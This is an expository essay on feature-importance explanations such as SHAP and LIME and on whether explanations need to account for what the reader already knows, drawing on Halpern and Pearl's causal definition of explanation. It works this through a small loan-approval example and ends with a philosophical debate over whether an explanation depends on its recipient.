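# Feature-Importance Explanations and the User's Prior Knowledge: Theory of Mind in Explainable AI

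## What importance scores say, and what they leave out about the reader

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to help people understand the outputs of automated systems. Much of it deals with predictors, which are models trained on past cases that take a description of a new case and return a number or a decision. A bank's predictor might take an applicant's income, debts and age and return a probability of default. Each item in the description is called a feature. A local explanation covers why the predictor gave a particular output, such as one applicant's probability of default, while a global explanation describes how the predictor behaves across all cases.

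Local explanations often take the form of importance scores, or feature attributions, which give the size and direction of each feature's contribution to the output as a single number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. The scores are the same for every reader. Some researchers regard that as a defect, because they think a score is at most part of an explanation until someone considers what the recipient already knows. Others hold that an explanation consists of facts about the model, and that adapting those facts to a listener is a separate matter of good communication. Which view is stronger depends partly on what the scores measure.

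### How SHAP and LIME produce scores

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the best-known scoring method. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built it on a rule from Lloyd Shapley in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work among players whose contributions depend on who else takes part. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

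Write $v(S)$ for the expected output when the features in a set $S$ take the values they have in this case and the remaining features stay open. With no features fixed, $v$ is simply the average output. Lundberg and Lee call this the base value and describe it as the prediction one would make "if we did not know any features". With every feature fixed, $v$ is the actual output. The score of feature $i$, out of the full set of features $F$, is

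$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference on the right is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A feature's SHAP score is therefore its average contribution over every order in which one could reveal the features.

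Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley value formula meets all three of these conditions. First, the base value and the scores must sum to the predictor's output (local accuracy). Second, a missing feature must score zero. Third, if the predictor changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, its score must not fall.

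Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had taken a different approach in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Their method, LIME, generates random variations of the case, records the predictor's output for each, and gives the most weight to those closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to the weighted results and uses its coefficients as the scores.

### A loan decision, worked through

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a very small predictor. It returns 1 (loan approved) if (income is high AND debt is low) OR the applicant has a guarantor, and 0 (loan refused) otherwise. For an applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor, it returns 1.

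Suppose that in the population the three features are independent and each is equally likely to take either value. There are then eight equally common types of applicant. Five of them get a loan: the four with a guarantor, and the one with high income and low debt but no guarantor. The average output is therefore 5/8. Fixing some features at this applicant's values and averaging over the rest gives the following average outputs.

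| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| Income high | 3/4 |
| Debt low | 3/4 |
| No guarantor | 1/4 |
| Income high, debt low | 1 |
| Income high, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| Debt low, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

Income can join an empty set, debt alone, guarantor alone, or both of the others. With three features the weights for these steps are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

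$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac58\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right)+\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac{7}{24}\approx 0.292$$

Debt plays the same role in the rule as income and also scores +0.292. The same calculation gives the missing guarantor −5/24, or −0.208. The three scores sum to 3/8, which is the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 5/8.

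The lack of a guarantor gets a negative score even though this applicant would have got the loan with or without one. It changes nothing when it is added after income and debt. The negative score comes from the orders in which it is added earlier, because people without guarantors get fewer loans on average.

### Regularities, interventions and causes in the world

Lundberg and Lee's theorem specifies how to average the contributions, but not what it means for a feature to "stay open". That phrase has two readings, which give different results when features depend on one another.

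The conditional (or observational) value function, $v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, averages the output $f$ over cases in a reference distribution, usually the training data, that share the fixed values. Its scores reflect regularities in that distribution. The interventional value function, $v(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, averages the output with the chosen inputs set directly and the others drawn from their usual joint distribution, as if the two groups were unrelated. Its scores reflect how the output changes when someone changes the predictor's inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree only when the features are mutually independent, as they are in the loan example.

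*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows that the conditional and interventional readings can give the same feature very different scores. In its example, the predictor copies its first feature and ignores its second, but in the data the two features always match, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, learning the second feature reveals the first on the conditional reading, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be revealed, the second feature scores 1/4, although the predictor never uses it. On the interventional reading it scores zero. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional reading is the right one. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional reading and used the interventional one only as an approximation that was easier to compute.

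Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. Following the interventional ranking cut the predicted odds of default far more than following the conditional one. This test measures success by the predictor's own output, so it favours interventional scores, which track the predictor. A second experiment tested how well the scores identified a mechanism outside the predictor, using a simulated drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores recovered more of the true genes because they spread credit over genes that vary together. Crediting a feature the model doesn't use can be useful in lending too,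 where a model may rely on proxies for a trait that its builders deliberately left out.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes drawbacks of both readings. Conditional scores require an additional model of how the features are related, while interventional scores depend on the predictor's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two as a source of controversy.

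Neither reading identifies causes in the world. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the output inside a technical system, and take no position on how the real features affect one another. A pay rise might help an applicant directly and also by letting them pay off debts, but the interventional score for income leaves out the second effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a variant that counts such indirect effects if someone supplies the causal relations among the features. A rejected applicant who reads an ordinary score as advice on what to change in life is assuming information about real-world causes that the calculation does not include.

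### Three readers, one set of scores

Now suppose three people who know the rule ask why the predictor approved the loan. Anna knows only one fact about the case, that the applicant's debt is low. Ben knows only that the income is high. Carla knows neither fact.

Anna needs to hear about the income, which together with the rule and the low debt guarantees approval. Ben needs to hear about the debt, and Carla needs both facts because either one alone leaves the decision open. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this intuition into a formal definition of explanation. Yet Anna, Ben and Carla all get the same scores (income +0.292, debt +0.292, guarantor −0.208), so half of the positive credit in Anna's copy goes to the low debt, which she already knew about.

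Before hearing the decision, someone who knew the rule and the low debt would put the chance of approval at 3/4. Learning of the high income would raise it to 1. The Shapley formula includes this increase of 1/4, which fits Anna's position, but averages it with the changes for people who know nothing or know something else.

The mathematics also allows replacing the general population with the applicants Anna considers possible, all of whom have low debt. The base value then becomes 3/4, and the scores become income +0.375, debt 0 and guarantor −0.125. But the common reference points that Sarpong and Commey list are an input of all zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. A practitioner can choose any of these without knowing who will read the result.

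### The criticism and its history

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to argue that finding causes and explaining them are different activities. Miller follows the psychologist Denis Hilton, for whom explaining always has three parts: someone explains something to someone. The explainer first works out why an event happened, then closes a gap in the other person's knowledge. Extracting causes and displaying them completes only the first stage. Miller adds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that different people have different alternatives in mind, whereas SHAP compares the output with the same average for everyone.

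People adapt their explanations to what their listeners know. Miller reports an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police file about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner who, they believed, knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought the partner didn't know about.

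Surplus information may do harm, even though Anna can skip the score for debt. Miller supports this with work by Tetlock and Boettger, who asked people to predict a student's grades from weekly hours of study. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme, apparently because people assumed that anything they were told must matter. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random. This evidence is indirect, since nobody in the study saw importance scores. Anna could surely manage with three features, though she might not with several hundred.

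In its strongest form, the criticism is that better scores cannot solve the problem. Even an exact calculation, using whichever reading of "open" suits the purpose, would not identify the fact that Anna lacks. Identifying it requires a representation of what Anna believes. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and reason with them. Miller argues that a system that explains itself to people needs some version of this ability, even if it only keeps track of what it has already told them. "Theory-of-mind gap" is a convenient name for the criticism, which several authors have made and which has no single founding paper.

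In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) ranked AI systems by how they explain themselves, on a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. Level 0 systems offer no explanation, and Level 1 systems, including SHAP and LIME, offer one type. Level 2 adds alternative explanations, Level 3 adds a model of the recipient's knowledge, and Level 4 adds conversation. They knew of no existing work at Levels 3 and 4, and stated that no explanation method took the recipient's knowledge into account.

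That statement is now out of date. *ProfileXAI* (2025) describes a system that runs SHAP, LIME and a third method, selects the most suitable one for the case, and has a language model write up the result for one of three types of user. A non-technical user, for instance, gets examples and little jargon. This answers the frequent complaint that scores suit only specialists, which *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (2025) sums up with the phrase "one-size-fits-all". But tailoring to a type of user does not help Anna and Ben, who may share a profession, a vocabulary and a level of skill, and differ only in which fact about the applicant they know.

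Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed LIME, saw part of the problem. They wrote that interpretability depends on the audience, and they counted on readers' prior knowledge to expose bad predictions. For example, a doctor who sees which symptoms led to a model's diagnosis can judge whether it makes sense. The researchers also suggested adapting the number of features in an explanation to what the user can handle, but they kept the number constant in their paper and left adapting it to future work.

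Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, make the same criticism from robotics. They find that XAI research concentrates on the AI system and often neglects the user's needs, and they propose building theory of mind into XAI methods. They also found the opposite fault in their own field, where none of eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction had checked whether what the robot conveyed to people matched its internal reasoning. This check matters because a robot could tailor its account perfectly to the listener and still give a false one. Their checklist is coarse (any study with human participants passes on plausibility), but that is unlikely to explain why all eight studies lacked such a check.

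Explanation systems that model the user are older than SHAP. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) traces the idea to the 1980s and 1990s, when Peter Gärdenfors, and later Urszula Chajewska and Halpern, observed in formal work that what explains an event to one agent may not explain it to another. In the same period, Weiner's BLAH and Cawsey's EDGE implemented the idea. BLAH gave explanations step by step and tailored them using a simple record of the user's knowledge. EDGE, which taught complex principles through dialogue, tracked both what the user knew about the topic and the user's general level of expertise. It asked direct questions, treated requests for clarification as signs of a gap, inferred further knowledge from the answers, and updated its model of the user during the conversation.

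Miller suspects that later researchers dropped this line of work because the task had changed. The early programs explained symbolic systems, whose rules were fairly easy to read, so their designers could concentrate on the conversation. With neural networks, the hard part became simplifying the predictor at all. The early systems also hadn't produced strong evidence that a user model improves understanding. Cawsey tried EDGE on a small number of people and, by Miller's account, never formally compared it with an alternative.

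## When a set of features is a full explanation for a given person

Anna, Ben and Carla all know the bank's rule, but each lacks different facts about the applicant. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define exactly when a fact fills a gap like this. Their definitions refer to both the event and what the person asking about it knows.

### Making the event less surprising

Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that whether one statement explains another depends on what a particular person knows. Given that knowledge, the explaining statement must raise the probability of the event in a non-trivial way. But someone who asks why an event happened already knows that it did, and so gives it a probability of 1, which cannot be raised. As Halpern and Pearl (2005) describe the theory in *Causes and Explanations*, Gärdenfors therefore uses a "contracted"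 knowledge state, the closest one in which the person is not yet sure of the event. For someone who has just heard about a loan decision, that is roughly what they believed beforehand.

One of Gärdenfors's examples is a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not where Johansson worked, needs to hear about his job. Someone who knows only about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer.

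In the loan example, Carla starts with a probability of 5/8 that the bank will approve. Learning that the income is high raises this to 3/4, so by Gärdenfors's test the income explains the loan to Carla. The income also explains the loan to Anna, because it makes her certain of approval. The low debt explains nothing to Anna, whose estimate already reflects it. The test therefore distinguishes Anna from Ben, but it is lenient in Carla's case, since she would still see a 1/4 chance of refusal after learning the income.

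Halpern and Pearl had two more serious objections. The first is that a falling barometer passes the test because it raises the probability of rain, but it doesn't explain the rain, since forcing the needle back up would not prevent it. The unused second feature in Janzing and colleagues' example would also wrongly pass, because learning its value reveals the output. The second objection is that an explanation can pass with irrelevant details added. "The bank approved the loan and it was a Tuesday" makes the approval certain, so it gets the highest possible score.

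### Halpern's definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the reference to a knowledge state but replaced the rise in probability with causation. Halpern revised their definition in a 2016 book, and *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the revised version to predictors. This definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations that determine some of them from others. A context sets the values of the variables that the equations don't determine. If a predictor's features don't influence one another, the only equation that matters is the predictor itself, and a context amounts to one complete set of feature values. The knowledge state K is the set of contexts that the recipient considers possible.

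The definition also needs a notion of actual cause. A set of facts is an actual cause of an output in a given context if it meets three conditions:

- The facts and the output both hold in that context.
- Changing the facts would change the output, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at the values they actually have.
- No smaller set of facts would do.

If changing the facts changes the output without holding anything else fixed, the facts are a but-for cause, meaning that the output would not have occurred without them. The allowance for holding other facts fixed deals with backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have shattered, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But if one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle shatters only if Suzy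 throws. This allowance has no effect in the loan example, where changing one feature leaves the others as they were anyway.

A cause can still consist of several facts. An applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor would still get the loan if any one of the three were missing. If both the guarantor and the high income were missing, the loan would be refused, so those two facts together are an actual cause. The guarantor and the low debt together are another.

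Write $X=x$ for a set of facts about the features and $\varphi$ for the output. Then $X=x$ is an explanation of $\varphi$ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- **Cause.** In every context in K where $X=x$ and $\varphi$ both hold, at least one of the facts in $X=x$ is part of an actual cause of $\varphi$. The rest of that cause may lie outside the explanation.
- **Sufficiency.** In every context in K, setting the features in $X$ to the values $x$ produces $\varphi$. This includes contexts where the features had other values to begin with.
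- **Minimality.** No smaller part of $X=x$ meets the conditions of cause and sufficiency.
- **Possibility.** K contains at least one context in which $X=x$ and $\varphi$ both hold.

These conditions block the unused feature, since overwriting it does nothing to the output, and minimality removes the Tuesday.

None of the four requires the explanation to be true. The false statement "The applicant has a guarantor" meets all of them for Anna, Ben and Carla, because a guarantor is always enough for a loan and none of the three can rule one out. Halpern and Pearl noticed this about their own version and pointed out that one can add the actual context and require the explanation to hold in it. The loan example below uses only true statements about the applicant.

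Few real predictors allow explanations that work in every context, so the definition also has a graded form. Suppose the recipient attaches probabilities to the contexts in K. A partial explanation then has a goodness $(\alpha,\beta)$, where

$$\alpha=\Pr\bigl(\text{some fact in }X=x\text{ is part of an actual cause of }\varphi\;\big|\;X=x\text{ and }\varphi\bigr)$$

$$\beta=\Pr\bigl(\text{setting }X\text{ to }x\text{ produces }\varphi\bigr)$$

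Here $\alpha$ measures how reliably the facts contribute to the output when the facts and the output are both present, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the facts guarantee the output. A full explanation has a goodness of (1, 1).

### Anna, Ben and Carla under the definition

For each reader, let K be the set of contexts they considered possible before hearing the decision. Anna knew that the debt was low, so her K contains four contexts: high or low income, each with or without a guarantor.

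"Income high" is a full explanation for Anna. Setting the income to high produces approval in all four contexts, because the debt is low in each of them. The income is high in two of the four. High income is a but-for cause of the loan in the context without a guarantor, and part of an actual cause, together with the guarantor, in the other. The explanation is also minimal, since an empty one would leave open the context with low income and no guarantor, where the bank refuses. The possibility condition holds too. Adding "debt low" would violate minimality. By the same steps, "debt low" is a full explanation for Ben.

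Carla considers all eight types of applicant possible. The table shows what happens to "income high" in each.

| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Loan approved? | Approved if income is set to high? | High income part of a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, alone |
| High | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the guarantor |
| High | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High | High | No | No | No | – |
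| Low | Low | No | No | Yes | – |
| Low | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Low | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Low | High | No | No | No | – |

Setting the income to high produces approval in six of the eight contexts, so $\beta=3/4$. In three contexts the income is high and the bank approves. The high income is part of a cause in two of them, but in the third the guarantor alone secures the loan, so $\alpha=2/3$. "Income high" is therefore a partial explanation for Carla, with goodness (2/3, 3/4), and "debt low" has the same goodness. The two facts together are sufficient in all eight contexts, and neither is sufficient alone, so their conjunction is minimal and is Carla's full explanation.

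This $\beta$ of 3/4 equals the average output in the SHAP calculation when income is fixed at high. When the output is either 0 or 1 and the calculation uses the interventional reading, the value $v(S)$ of a set of features is exactly the $\beta$ of the corresponding facts, relative to the population used for the averages. SHAP therefore computes the sufficiency of every subset before it computes its scores. Carla's full explanation is the subset containing income and debt, which has an average output of 1. The final averaging obscures this by giving income and debt separate scores.

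### How the 2005 version differs

In Halpern and Pearl's original 2005 definition, K contains only contexts in which the event happened. Anna's K would shrink from four contexts to three, because the bank refuses applicants with low income, low debt and no guarantor. The original definition also requires the facts to cause the event in every context in K where they are true, rather than requiring that setting the facts produce the event throughout K. It uses an earlier definition of actual cause, which allows the other variables to take, within limits, values they did not actually have. The original and revised versions give the same full explanations in the loan example but can differ elsewhere. In *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, McAreavey and Liu (2023) suspect that Halpern revised the definition because the original gave counterintuitive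 results in many standard examples. They add that a third definition, by Borner, responds to counterintuitive results from the revised version.

The older measure of goodness is the probability that the facts cause the event, given that both hold. For Carla and "income high" it is 2/3, the same as $\alpha$. Halpern and Pearl pair it with explanatory power, which measures how likely the facts were to cause the event, judged before the decision was known. Among the four types of applicant with high income, two get the loan at least partly because of their income, so the explanatory power is 1/2. Gärdenfors's measure gives 3/4, because it also counts the applicant with high debt who gets the loan entirely because of a guarantor.

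In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) object that an explanation can have perfect goodness under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 measure and still be extremely unlikely to be true. Halpern and Pearl had acknowledged this kind of tension, but their theory offers no way to trade goodness against probability.

The 2005 version also requires that the recipient doesn't already know the explanation. Chockler and Halpern leave this condition out. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), which restates the revised definition, keeps it as optional and calls an explanation "nontrivial" if the recipient could not have worked it out from the event. Anna's explanation is nontrivial because an approval could also have come from a guarantor. If Anna had known there was no guarantor, she could have worked out the high income from the approval alone.

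Without the condition, the partial explanation "debt low" gets a goodness of (2/3, 3/4) relative to Anna's own K, even though she already knew it and it doesn't raise the chance of approval. Anyone using the graded measure to decide what to tell people should probably restore the condition.

Restoring the requirement that the person not already know the explanation creates another problem, which Harding and colleagues illustrate with a house fire. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that it hadn't rained for a while, but not which of these can cause fires. "It had a thatched roof" seems a good answer to his question, even though he already knew it. One could reply that Bob learns something new about causes from this answer. Halpern and Pearl's more general definition can express this. In that definition, K, the set of possibilities the person considers, contains pairs of a causal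 model and a context. An explanation has two parts, a statement about how the causes work and a set of facts. Bob would learn from the first part that thatch spreads fire.

This general form matters for predictors. Loan applicants, for example, usually know their own income and debts but have never seen the bank's rule. They need the part of the explanation that is about the model, because a list of their own features, however well chosen, would only tell them what they already know.

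### Turning scores into facts

These definitions apply to sets of facts, so someone has to convert a list of scores into a set before using them. The usual way is to keep the k features with the highest scores or every feature that scores above some threshold.

Keeping the applicant's top two features, income and debt, gives Carla a full explanation but gives Anna and Ben one more fact than they need. Income and debt tie for first place, so keeping only one means choosing between them arbitrarily, which will satisfy either Anna or Ben by luck. A threshold of 0.2 on the absolute score includes the missing guarantor (−0.208), which is not part of a full explanation for any reader who knows the rule. Gaining a guarantor can never turn an approval into a rejection, so lacking one is never part of a cause of approval and never helps guarantee it.

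Even a cleverer conversion rule could not always find the full explanation from the scores alone, because identical scores can go with different full explanations. Suppose a bank runs three independent checks, each of which half of all applicants pass, and an applicant passes all three. One possible rule approves anyone who passes at least two checks, and another approves anyone who passes an odd number. Both rules approve half of all applicants and treat the checks alike, so SHAP gives each check a score of +1/6. For a reader who knows nothing about the applicant, any two passes are a full explanation under the "at least two" rule, but all three are needed under the "odd number" rule. Only further queries to the predictor can distinguish the two cases.

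The image tool ReX makes such queries. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how ReX ranks the pixels of an image by importance, then starts from a fully masked image and reveals pixels in order of rank until the classifier returns the original label. The revealed pixels are sufficient for the label, though the set may not be quite minimal. On average they make up 3 to 5 per cent of the image. The same procedure can be applied to rankings from other tools, because it needs only an order and access to the classifier.

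The procedure also works for the loan when income and debt are at the top of the ranking. If the masked case is an applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor, revealing the high income alone does not change the decision, but revealing the low debt as well leads to approval. The result is Carla's explanation, but it has been tested only in the masked context. If the mask had included a guarantor, the procedure would have stopped before revealing anything.

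### LIME and SHAP tested with every input possible

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal and colleagues (2021) applied Halpern's definition to importance scores on real data. They took K to be the set of all possible inputs, which puts every reader in Carla's position. They interpret LIME and SHAP as estimating something like $\beta$, the power of a feature value to produce the output. Counterfactual explanations, which show altered versions of the case that get a different output, are closer to $\alpha$.

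A feature can be a but-for cause of an output even when SHAP gives it a score of 0. For example, a toy predictor returns 1 if $0.45x_1+0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and the case to explain has both features at their maximum of 1. With the median of the data as its reference point, SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Yet lowering $x_2$ alone to 0.49 changes the output. With the whole training set as the reference, the scores become 0.69 and 0.28.

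For the main experiment, Mothilal and colleagues trained predictors on three standard datasets: Adult-Income and LendingClub, with 8 features each, and German-Credit, with 20. They drew 200 test cases from each and used two programs that search for counterfactual examples. To measure how necessary a highly ranked feature was, they let the programs change only that feature and counted how often the output changed. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed, let the programs change all the others, and checked how much harder it became to change the output.

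The top features did poorly on both measures. In German-Credit, necessity was below 50 per cent for each of the three highest-ranked features, and often below 30 per cent, while changing the features outside the top three changed the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero in Adult-Income and German-Credit. In LendingClub it stayed below 20 per cent with the program that looks for varied counterfactuals, even though one feature, a loan grade assigned by the company, dominates the predictions there. Sufficiency was similarly low when all of the top three features were held fixed at once.

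The ranking had some meaning, since features with higher scores were generally more necessary. But in a fourth dataset, on hospital admissions with 222 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of the cases, that third feature was the severity level a nurse had assigned on arrival.

Some of these figures make the scores look worse than they are. The German-Credit comparison sets one feature against seventeen others, which would have to be very weak to score lower together. The programs also had to find up to eight distinct counterfactuals per case. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so it can supply at most one, and its measured necessity must fall as the target rises. Mothilal and colleagues also ran SHAP with the median as its reference point to save time, which they say may have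 limited it. The low sufficiency of the top three features together is harder to explain in these ways. A reader who knows nothing about a case except its top three features will usually be left with many possible inputs that lead to a different output.

Logic-based research on explanation makes the same assumption about the reader. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of a bank that lends only to applicants who have a job and are either male or own property. Alice has a job but is not male and owns no property, so the bank turns her down. An "abductive explanation" is a minimal set of her features that guarantees this decision whatever her other features are. Here, the set consists of both her sex and her lack of property. Someone who already knew that she owns no property would need to be told only that she is not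 male, which is also the fact that shows the bank's bias. Liu and Lorini also represent uncertainty about the input, but it is the classifier's uncertainty rather than the reader's.

### What a restricted K can express

Chockler and Halpern agree that the analysis by Mothilal and colleagues is useful, but point out that it departs from Halpern's definition, including in its choice of K and its cause condition. Halpern requires at least one fact in the explanation to be part of an actual cause, which may also include facts the explanation doesn't mention. Mothilal and colleagues require the explanation to contain a whole cause.

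In an election with three voters, each can vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. By Halpern's definition, "A voted for the candidate" fully explains the victory. If A and C both voted for the candidate, A's vote is still part of an actual cause, which is the two votes together. But A's vote fails the stricter condition because removing it alone would not change the result. Only a list of all three votes passes, because only that list contains a whole cause in every context where it is true. This seems a strange requirement when one vote is enough to win.

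This objection applies to the but-for test that Mothilal and colleagues use in practice, but not to their formal definition of cause, if that definition is read literally. The definition lets the other features take any values, not only their actual ones. We can therefore suppose that B and C abstain, which makes A's vote a cause. Chockler and Halpern regard allowing any values as an oversight.

The same issue arises with images. A classifier may label a picture "cat" because of the ears and nose, because of the tail and hind paws, or because of the front paws and fur. Each group is a reasonable explanation, and each meets Halpern's definition if K contains the original picture and all partly covered versions of it. The stricter condition accepts only the three groups combined. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, ReX found that the rear tyre was sufficient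 for the label, and so was a different set of pixels around the front tyre, with a small piece from the rear. A single ranking can place both regions near the top, but it doesn't show that either is sufficient without the other.

One might want to give an explanation such as "either the ears and nose or the tail and hind paws". Halpern and Pearl excluded explanations with "or" because a list of every possible cause but one, joined by "or", would count as an explanation, and adding the last cause would make it trivial. Halpern and Pass (2025) still describe attempts to extend causal models to such statements as far from straightforward.

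Restricting K matters most in explanations of absence. Suppose a classifier returns "no tumour" for a brain scan. Tumours are rare, so if K reflects the general population, almost any single pixel is an excellent partial explanation, even though no doctor would accept one pixel as the reason. Fixing that pixel leaves the answer at "no tumour" in nearly every scan, so $\beta$ is close to 1. $\alpha$ can also be high if the pixel would have to change, along with others, for a tumour to appear.

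Chockler and Halpern solve this by keeping the definition and changing what counts as possible. The probabilities should come from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be very close to 1, so that the explanation has to cover all the likely sites. Alternatively, K can contain only scans in which everything outside the most suspicious regions is blank, so that the explanation concentrates on those regions, as a radiologist would when talking to a colleague. They say no existing tool can explain an absence, because all of them start by ranking pixels, and a tumour could have been anywhere.

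This is a proposal without an experiment, and it stretches the meaning of K. Here K stands for what the two experts agree to set aside, which depends on what they choose to discuss as much as on what they know. A radiologist doesn't believe that the rest of the brain is blank. Sometimes the user's question shows what can be set aside. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of someone who asks why a classifier labelled a bird a crow rather than a magpie. The person clearly accepts that it is a bird, so scores that highlight the beak and feathers don't help. The answer should mention the white colouring that a magpie would have.

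### What a model of K does for a score

There are two ways to combine a score with a model of the reader's knowledge. The simpler one keeps the scores and changes how they are converted into a set of facts. A program can start with the facts the reader already has, add others in order of their score, and stop once the predictor returns the same output in every context in K. For Anna it starts with the low debt, adds the high income and stops. For Ben it adds the low debt, and for Carla it adds both. The scores determine only the order of the search. They still save effort when there are hundreds of features, since Chockler, Kelly and colleagues show that finding exact explanations is computationally intractable. But a poor order can lead to a set with unnecessary facts.

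The other way is to recompute the scores with K in place of the general population. For Anna, this reduces the score for debt to zero because she already knows about it. However, recomputing doesn't remove features that play no part in causing the output, so the missing guarantor keeps a negative score even though its absence doesn't help explain the output to anyone.

It also doesn't show how strong the remaining facts are. Suppose the applicant had a guarantor as well as a high income and low debt, and Anna again knows only about the debt. The high income and the guarantor are now each a full explanation for Anna, since either one guarantees the loan. The recomputed score for each is +0.125. Without the guarantor, high income still guarantees approval for Anna, but its score is +0.375, three times as large. Someone reading +0.125 next to each fact could easily conclude that each contributes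 a little and that both are needed.

Knowing K also doesn't determine which of the two facts to mention, because both meet every condition in the definition. Choosing between them would require information outside K, such as what the reader wants to do with the answer.

All of this assumes that someone can write K down. With three yes/no features there are 8 contexts and 255 possible knowledge states, not counting probabilities. Twenty such features give more than a million contexts. A practical system would need a shorter description, such as a list of the facts the reader has already seen, but that works only if the reader's uncertainty consists of missing facts about the case. If an applicant knew every fact about the case but nothing about the bank's rule, the list would be complete but wouldn't show what the applicant still needs to know.

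## Whether the recipient belongs in the definition of explanation

Halpern's definition refers to the recipient through K, so "income high" can give Anna a full explanation of the loan and Carla only a partial one. A defender of importance scores could object that Halpern has confused what explains an approval with what is worth telling a particular person about it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s over whether explanation depends on the recipient. If the defender is right, correct scores explain a decision to everyone, and a user model only helps with presentation. If not, a score is an incomplete explanation until someone relates it to what the reader knows.

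### Explanations as facts about dependence

The philosopher Wesley Salmon held an "ontic" view, which identifies an explanation with the states of affairs that people refer to when they explain something. Lloyd and Anderson write in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) that, on this view, the wording is a necessary concession to human communication and can vary while the explanation stays the same. Michael Strevens takes a similar position in his book *Depth*, describing an explanation as "something out in the world, a set of facts to be discovered" (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He compares philosophers who study how scientists communicate to astronomers who study distortion in the atmosphere to see the stars more clearly (quoted in Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, 2025).

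Salmon and Strevens can both accept that audiences differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, James Woodward and Lauren Ross give the example of starlight that bends as it passes the sun. The equations of general relativity may enlighten a physicist but mean nothing to a layperson. On the ontic view, the equations describe what explains the bending even if the layperson doesn't understand them. This view is attractive because it separates a correct explanation from one that an audience merely accepts.

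Salmon later took up Peter Railton's idea, which allows for incomplete explanations. Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that sets out everything relevant to why an event happened. In his account, a statement is explanatory to the extent that it would reduce the uncertainty of someone who understood the terms but had not seen the text.

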